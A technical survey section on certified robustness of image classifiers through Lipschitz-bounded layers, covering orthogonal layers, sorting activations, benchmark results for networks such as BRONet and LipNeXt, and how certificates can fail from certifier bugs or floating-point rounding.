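Every robust accuracy reported so far is an upper limit, because a better attack might lower it. Lipschitz-bounded layers provide a lower limit. They restrict how much a network can magnify any change to its input, so the defender can prove, image by image, that no perturbation below a certain length changes the label. A correct proof holds against every attack, but only for small perturbations. The best CIFAR-10 network found, from 2026, correctly classifies 81.7% of images with a guarantee against changes of Euclidean length up to 36/255 (0.141 on the 0-to-1 scale). By comparison, a change of 8/255 in every pixel value is twelve times as long.

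### From layer constants to a certificate

A layer $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if $L$ is the smallest number for which

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2\le L\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

holds for every pair of inputs. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, $L$ is the matrix's largest singular value. The constants of successive layers multiply, so a network made only of layers with constants of 1 or less, known as 1-Lipschitz layers, can't magnify a change at all.

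Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how this leads to a guarantee, or certificate. Suppose the top score leads the next one by $m$. A perturbation $\delta$ moves the whole set of scores by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$. The most harmful way to use that movement is to lower the top score and raise its rival by the same amount, $L\|\delta\|_2/\sqrt2$ each, which reduces the lead by $\sqrt2L\|\delta\|_2$. The label therefore can't change as long as

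$$\|\delta\|_2<\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

With $L=1$, a lead of 0.2 certifies a radius of about 0.141, or 36/255. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a 32×32 colour image by 8/255, the usual limit, gives a perturbation of length √3,072 × 0.0314, or about 1.74, which is outside the certified radius. A perturbation of length 0.141 spread evenly over the image changes each value by only about 0.65 of a level on the 0-to-255 scale. Certifying a radius of 1.74 would take a lead of about 2.46.

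Computing the certificate requires only the scores from one forward pass. It guarantees that the label is stable within the certified radius, but the label may still be wrong. Certified accuracy counts only the images that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least the stated radius.

For an ordinary network, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is far too large to be a useful bound. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 give a bound of about a million, so a lead of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.000007. A large lead does not by itself make a prediction robust. In a CIFAR-10 example from Brau and colleagues, a perturbation of about 0.07 is enough to erase an ordinary ResNet-56's lead of 10.2, while a 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

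A small Lipschitz constant also means little by itself. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) point out in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that scaling down all the scores shrinks the constant and the lead by the same factor, so the radius stays the same.

Some of the layers described earlier can't be part of such a network. k-WTA is discontinuous, so it has no Lipschitz constant. Self-attention doesn't have one either, because its output depends on products of its inputs and its slope has no upper limit. The same is true of the Gaussian denoising block, which computes its weights in the same way.

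### Keeping the weights orthogonal

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing its length, so all its singular values are 1. Parseval networks, which Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, introduced, keep each weight matrix $W$ close to orthogonal. Training includes a penalty,

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2,$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries and $I$ is the identity matrix. With a suitable step size, one gradient step on the penalty changes a singular value $\sigma$ to $\sigma\left(1+\tfrac12(1-\sigma^2)\right)$. A value of 0.8 becomes 0.944 and then 0.995.

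But each update for the classification loss pushes the weights away from orthogonality again, and only a few correcting steps are practical during training. The weights end up nearly orthogonal, which is not enough for a certificate that assumes $L=1$. Fifty layers, each with a constant of 1.05, can magnify a change more than eleven times. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama also object that Parseval networks don't account for batch normalization, which can enlarge a change, and that near-orthogonal weights can't discard features the network doesn't need. Cisse and colleagues reported that their networks matched the best accuracy of the time on CIFAR-10 and were more robust to adversarial attacks than ordinary ones, but this result does not guarantee robustness.

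Later methods make the weights orthogonal by construction. Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix, and a formula turns it into an orthogonal one. Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, used

$$Q=(I-A)(I+A)^{-1},\qquad A=B-B^\top,$$

where $B$ is the unrestricted matrix. For example,

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\-0.5&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{gives}\quad Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix},$$

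which is a rotation. It sends (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), also of length 1.

Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal, because neighbouring positions of the filter overlap. A filter with the two weights 0.6 and 0.8 has length 1, yet on a constant signal it outputs 1.4 times its input. Trockman and Kolter therefore apply a Fourier transform first. If the filter wraps around at the image's edges, the convolution becomes a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency. Making each of these matrices orthogonal and transforming the result back makes the whole convolution orthogonal.

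The block reflector layer (BRO) does the same with a different formula. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the reflection $Q=I-2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$. The matrix $V$ can be narrow, which saves memory and time. The formula is also exact, whereas two earlier layers, SOC and LOT, approximate an orthogonal convolution with a truncated series or repeated steps and can slightly exceed the limit.

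### Sorting instead of switching off

ReLU never enlarges a change, so it is 1-Lipschitz, but it often shrinks changes, which can keep the network from using the full slope of 1 it is allowed. This matters because the certificate assumes that an attacker can reduce the top class's lead over the runner-up at the maximum permitted rate. If the lead grows more slowly than that as an image moves away from the decision boundary, it is smaller than it could have been, and so is the certified radius.

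Suppose a ReLU network with one input $x$ has to compute $|x|$. The first layer outputs $x/\sqrt2$ and $-x/\sqrt2$, where dividing by $\sqrt2$ keeps the layer's Lipschitz constant at 1. ReLU sets the negative value to zero and leaves the other, $|x|/\sqrt2$. The last layer also has weights of $1/\sqrt2$, so the network outputs $|x|/2$. This is half the permitted slope, which halves the certified radius.

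Sorting avoids this because it only reorders the values, so nothing is lost. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) introduces GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin. In the example, MaxMin outputs $|x|/\sqrt2$ and $-|x|/\sqrt2$. The last layer subtracts the second from the first, with the same weights as before, and gets exactly $|x|$.

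Both k-WTA and MaxMin compare a layer's values with one another, but they have opposite effects on a perturbation. When the second of the values 3.0 and 2.9 rises by 0.15 to 3.05, the output of k-WTA moves by about 4.3. MaxMin's output goes from (3.0, 2.9) to (3.05, 3.0), a distance of 0.11, which is smaller than the change in the input.

Saturating activations shrink changes even more than ReLU does. The sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, so four sigmoids in a row shrink a change to at most 1/256 of its size. Rescaling the sigmoid can raise its slope to 1 at the centre, but the slope stays below 1 on the flat parts, where the saturating networks of 2017 kept their units.

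Several other activations work as well as sorting in principle. According to *Improving Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks by Learning Activation Functions* (2022), 1-Lipschitz networks with the absolute value, GroupSort or a ReLU with a learned slope for negative inputs can all represent the same functions. Ordinary ReLU can also recover its lost slope through a skip connection. The convex potential layer (CPL) computes

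$$x-\frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}\,W^\top\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b),$$

which is 1-Lipschitz for any weights. With a single input, $W=-1$ and $b=0$, it is exactly $|x|$. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, proved that 1-Lipschitz networks with ReLU and skip connections can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output. Whether this holds for several outputs, as a classifier with many classes needs, is still unknown.

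### What the layers cost

Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024), in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, tested seven layers in the same architecture, with the same loss and MaxMin activations. Each network had 24 hours of training on one graphics processor. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for whichever of four network sizes had the highest certified accuracy:

| Layer | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 | Work per image once trained |
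|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | Series of repeated convolutions | 76.9% | 66.3% | Many convolutions |
| CPL | Skip connection with a limited correction | 76.8% | 65.2% | Two convolutions |
| LOT | Inverse square root at each frequency | 76.6% | 64.6% | Fourier transforms |
| SLL | CPL with AOL's rescaling | 75.3% | 62.8% | Two convolutions |
| AOL | Rescaled weights | 73.7% | 61.5% | One convolution |
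| BCOP | Filter built from orthogonal matrices | 74.6% | 61.5% | One convolution |
| Cayley | Cayley transform at each frequency | 74.2% | 61.1% | Fourier transforms |

Compared with a standard convolution, SOC took about three times as long per epoch and CPL only slightly longer. The largest LOT network didn't fit into 80 GB of memory. Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall, and AOL or BCOP if classification has to be fast. CPL also did best on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, with 82.4% certified accuracy against 80.1% for BCOP.

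They noticed that layers with a built-in skip connection (SOC, CPL and SLL) generally did better than the rest. Adding a 1-Lipschitz layer's input to its output can double a change in the input, so these three layers are designed to keep the sum 1-Lipschitz.

The ranking depends on the setting. Lai and colleagues put seven kinds of layer into a larger network and added generated training images. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% for LOT to 78.3% for BRO, and Cayley, last in the earlier comparison, beat both LOT and SLL. This comparison was also uneven, because memory limits meant using fewer layers for some methods, with only two for LOT.

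### The best certified results of 2025 and 2026

The best convolutional results found are from BRONet, which Lai and colleagues built from their layer. The best overall are from LipNeXt, a network without convolutions described in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). Hu, Hu and Fredrikson proved that a single-channel filter that wraps around at the edges can preserve every distance only if it has one nonzero weight, of 1 or −1, so it only shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore mixes channels with orthogonal matrices and shifts some channels by one pixel to combine neighbouring positions. Training moves each matrix within the set of orthogonal matrices, so it needs neither a penalty nor a conversion formula to keep them orthogonal.

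| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BRONet (2025) | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt (2026) | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100, BRONet (2025) | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100, LipNeXt (2026) | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| ImageNet, BRONet (2025) | 52.3% | 40.7% | 30.3% | 21.6% |
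| ImageNet, LipNeXt (2026) | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |

The radii are Euclidean lengths on the 0-to-1 scale. All the networks trained on extra generated images except LipNeXt on ImageNet.

Much of LipNeXt's lead comes from size. Its CIFAR networks here have 512 million parameters to BRONet's 68 million, and on ImageNet it has two billion to BRONet's 86 million. When both had about 65 million parameters and used no generated images, LipNeXt led by only 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 36/255, but by 3.4 points at 108/255. Generated images made a larger difference, raising BRONet from 70.6% to 78.3% at 36/255. Still, LipNeXt kept improving up to two billion parameters, whereas earlier Lipschitz networks had gained little from extra size.

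Hu and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet network for a radius of 1. It had 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network. That radius is common in work on randomised smoothing, which needs no special layer but gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability.

### Why certified accuracy is lower than accuracy under attack

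The CIFAR-10 figure of 81.7% is not directly comparable with the 71.07% that an adversarially trained network kept under AutoAttack in 2023, because the two tests allowed different changes to the image. The adversarially trained network faced changes of up to 8/255 in every value, which can add up to a length of 1.74. LipNeXt's certified accuracy falls to 55.8% at a length of only 0.42. However, the certificate at 36/255 covers a change of 36 levels in a single value, which the 8/255 limit forbids.

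Part of the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack exists because the certificate is conservative. It assumes that the scores change as fast as the Lipschitz constant allows, in the most harmful direction, all the way to the decision boundary. If the top class's lead shrinks at only half that rate, the nearest adversarial example is twice as far away as the certified radius. For a given network and perturbation budget, true robust accuracy lies between the two figures.

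The constraint itself causes the rest. A network whose scores can change only slowly has trouble separating similar images of different classes, and Lai and colleagues argue that it can't give every training image a large lead. Their loss function therefore gives less weight to images that already have a comfortable lead, which leaves more capacity for the others. The AOL network they list for CIFAR-10 shows the trade-off. Its certified accuracy at 108/255 is higher than that of BRONet without generated images (49.0% against 42.5%), but its clean accuracy is lower (71.6% against 81.6%).

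### Can an attack overturn a certificate?

An attack can't overturn a correct certificate, even with BPDA, EOT or unlimited queries, because the proof covers every perturbation within the radius. The guarantee also doesn't depend on hiding the gradient, which an attacker can still follow to look for adversarial examples outside the radius.

A certificate can be wrong, however, if the software that computes it has errors. The power method, a common way to estimate a matrix's largest singular value, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes $L$ too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a published certifier whose flaws let it declare a model robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though too many of the images had adversarial examples within that radius for the percentage to be correct.

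Rounding is a subtler problem. The proof treats the network as a function of real numbers, but computers round at every step, so the network's actual output changes in tiny jumps and is not a Lipschitz function. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found counterexamples to the certificates of a formally verified certifier, even though the certifier itself used exact arithmetic. Someone who controls the weights can produce false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. Murray proposes calculating how much rounding could change the scores anywhere within the radius and allowing for that as well.
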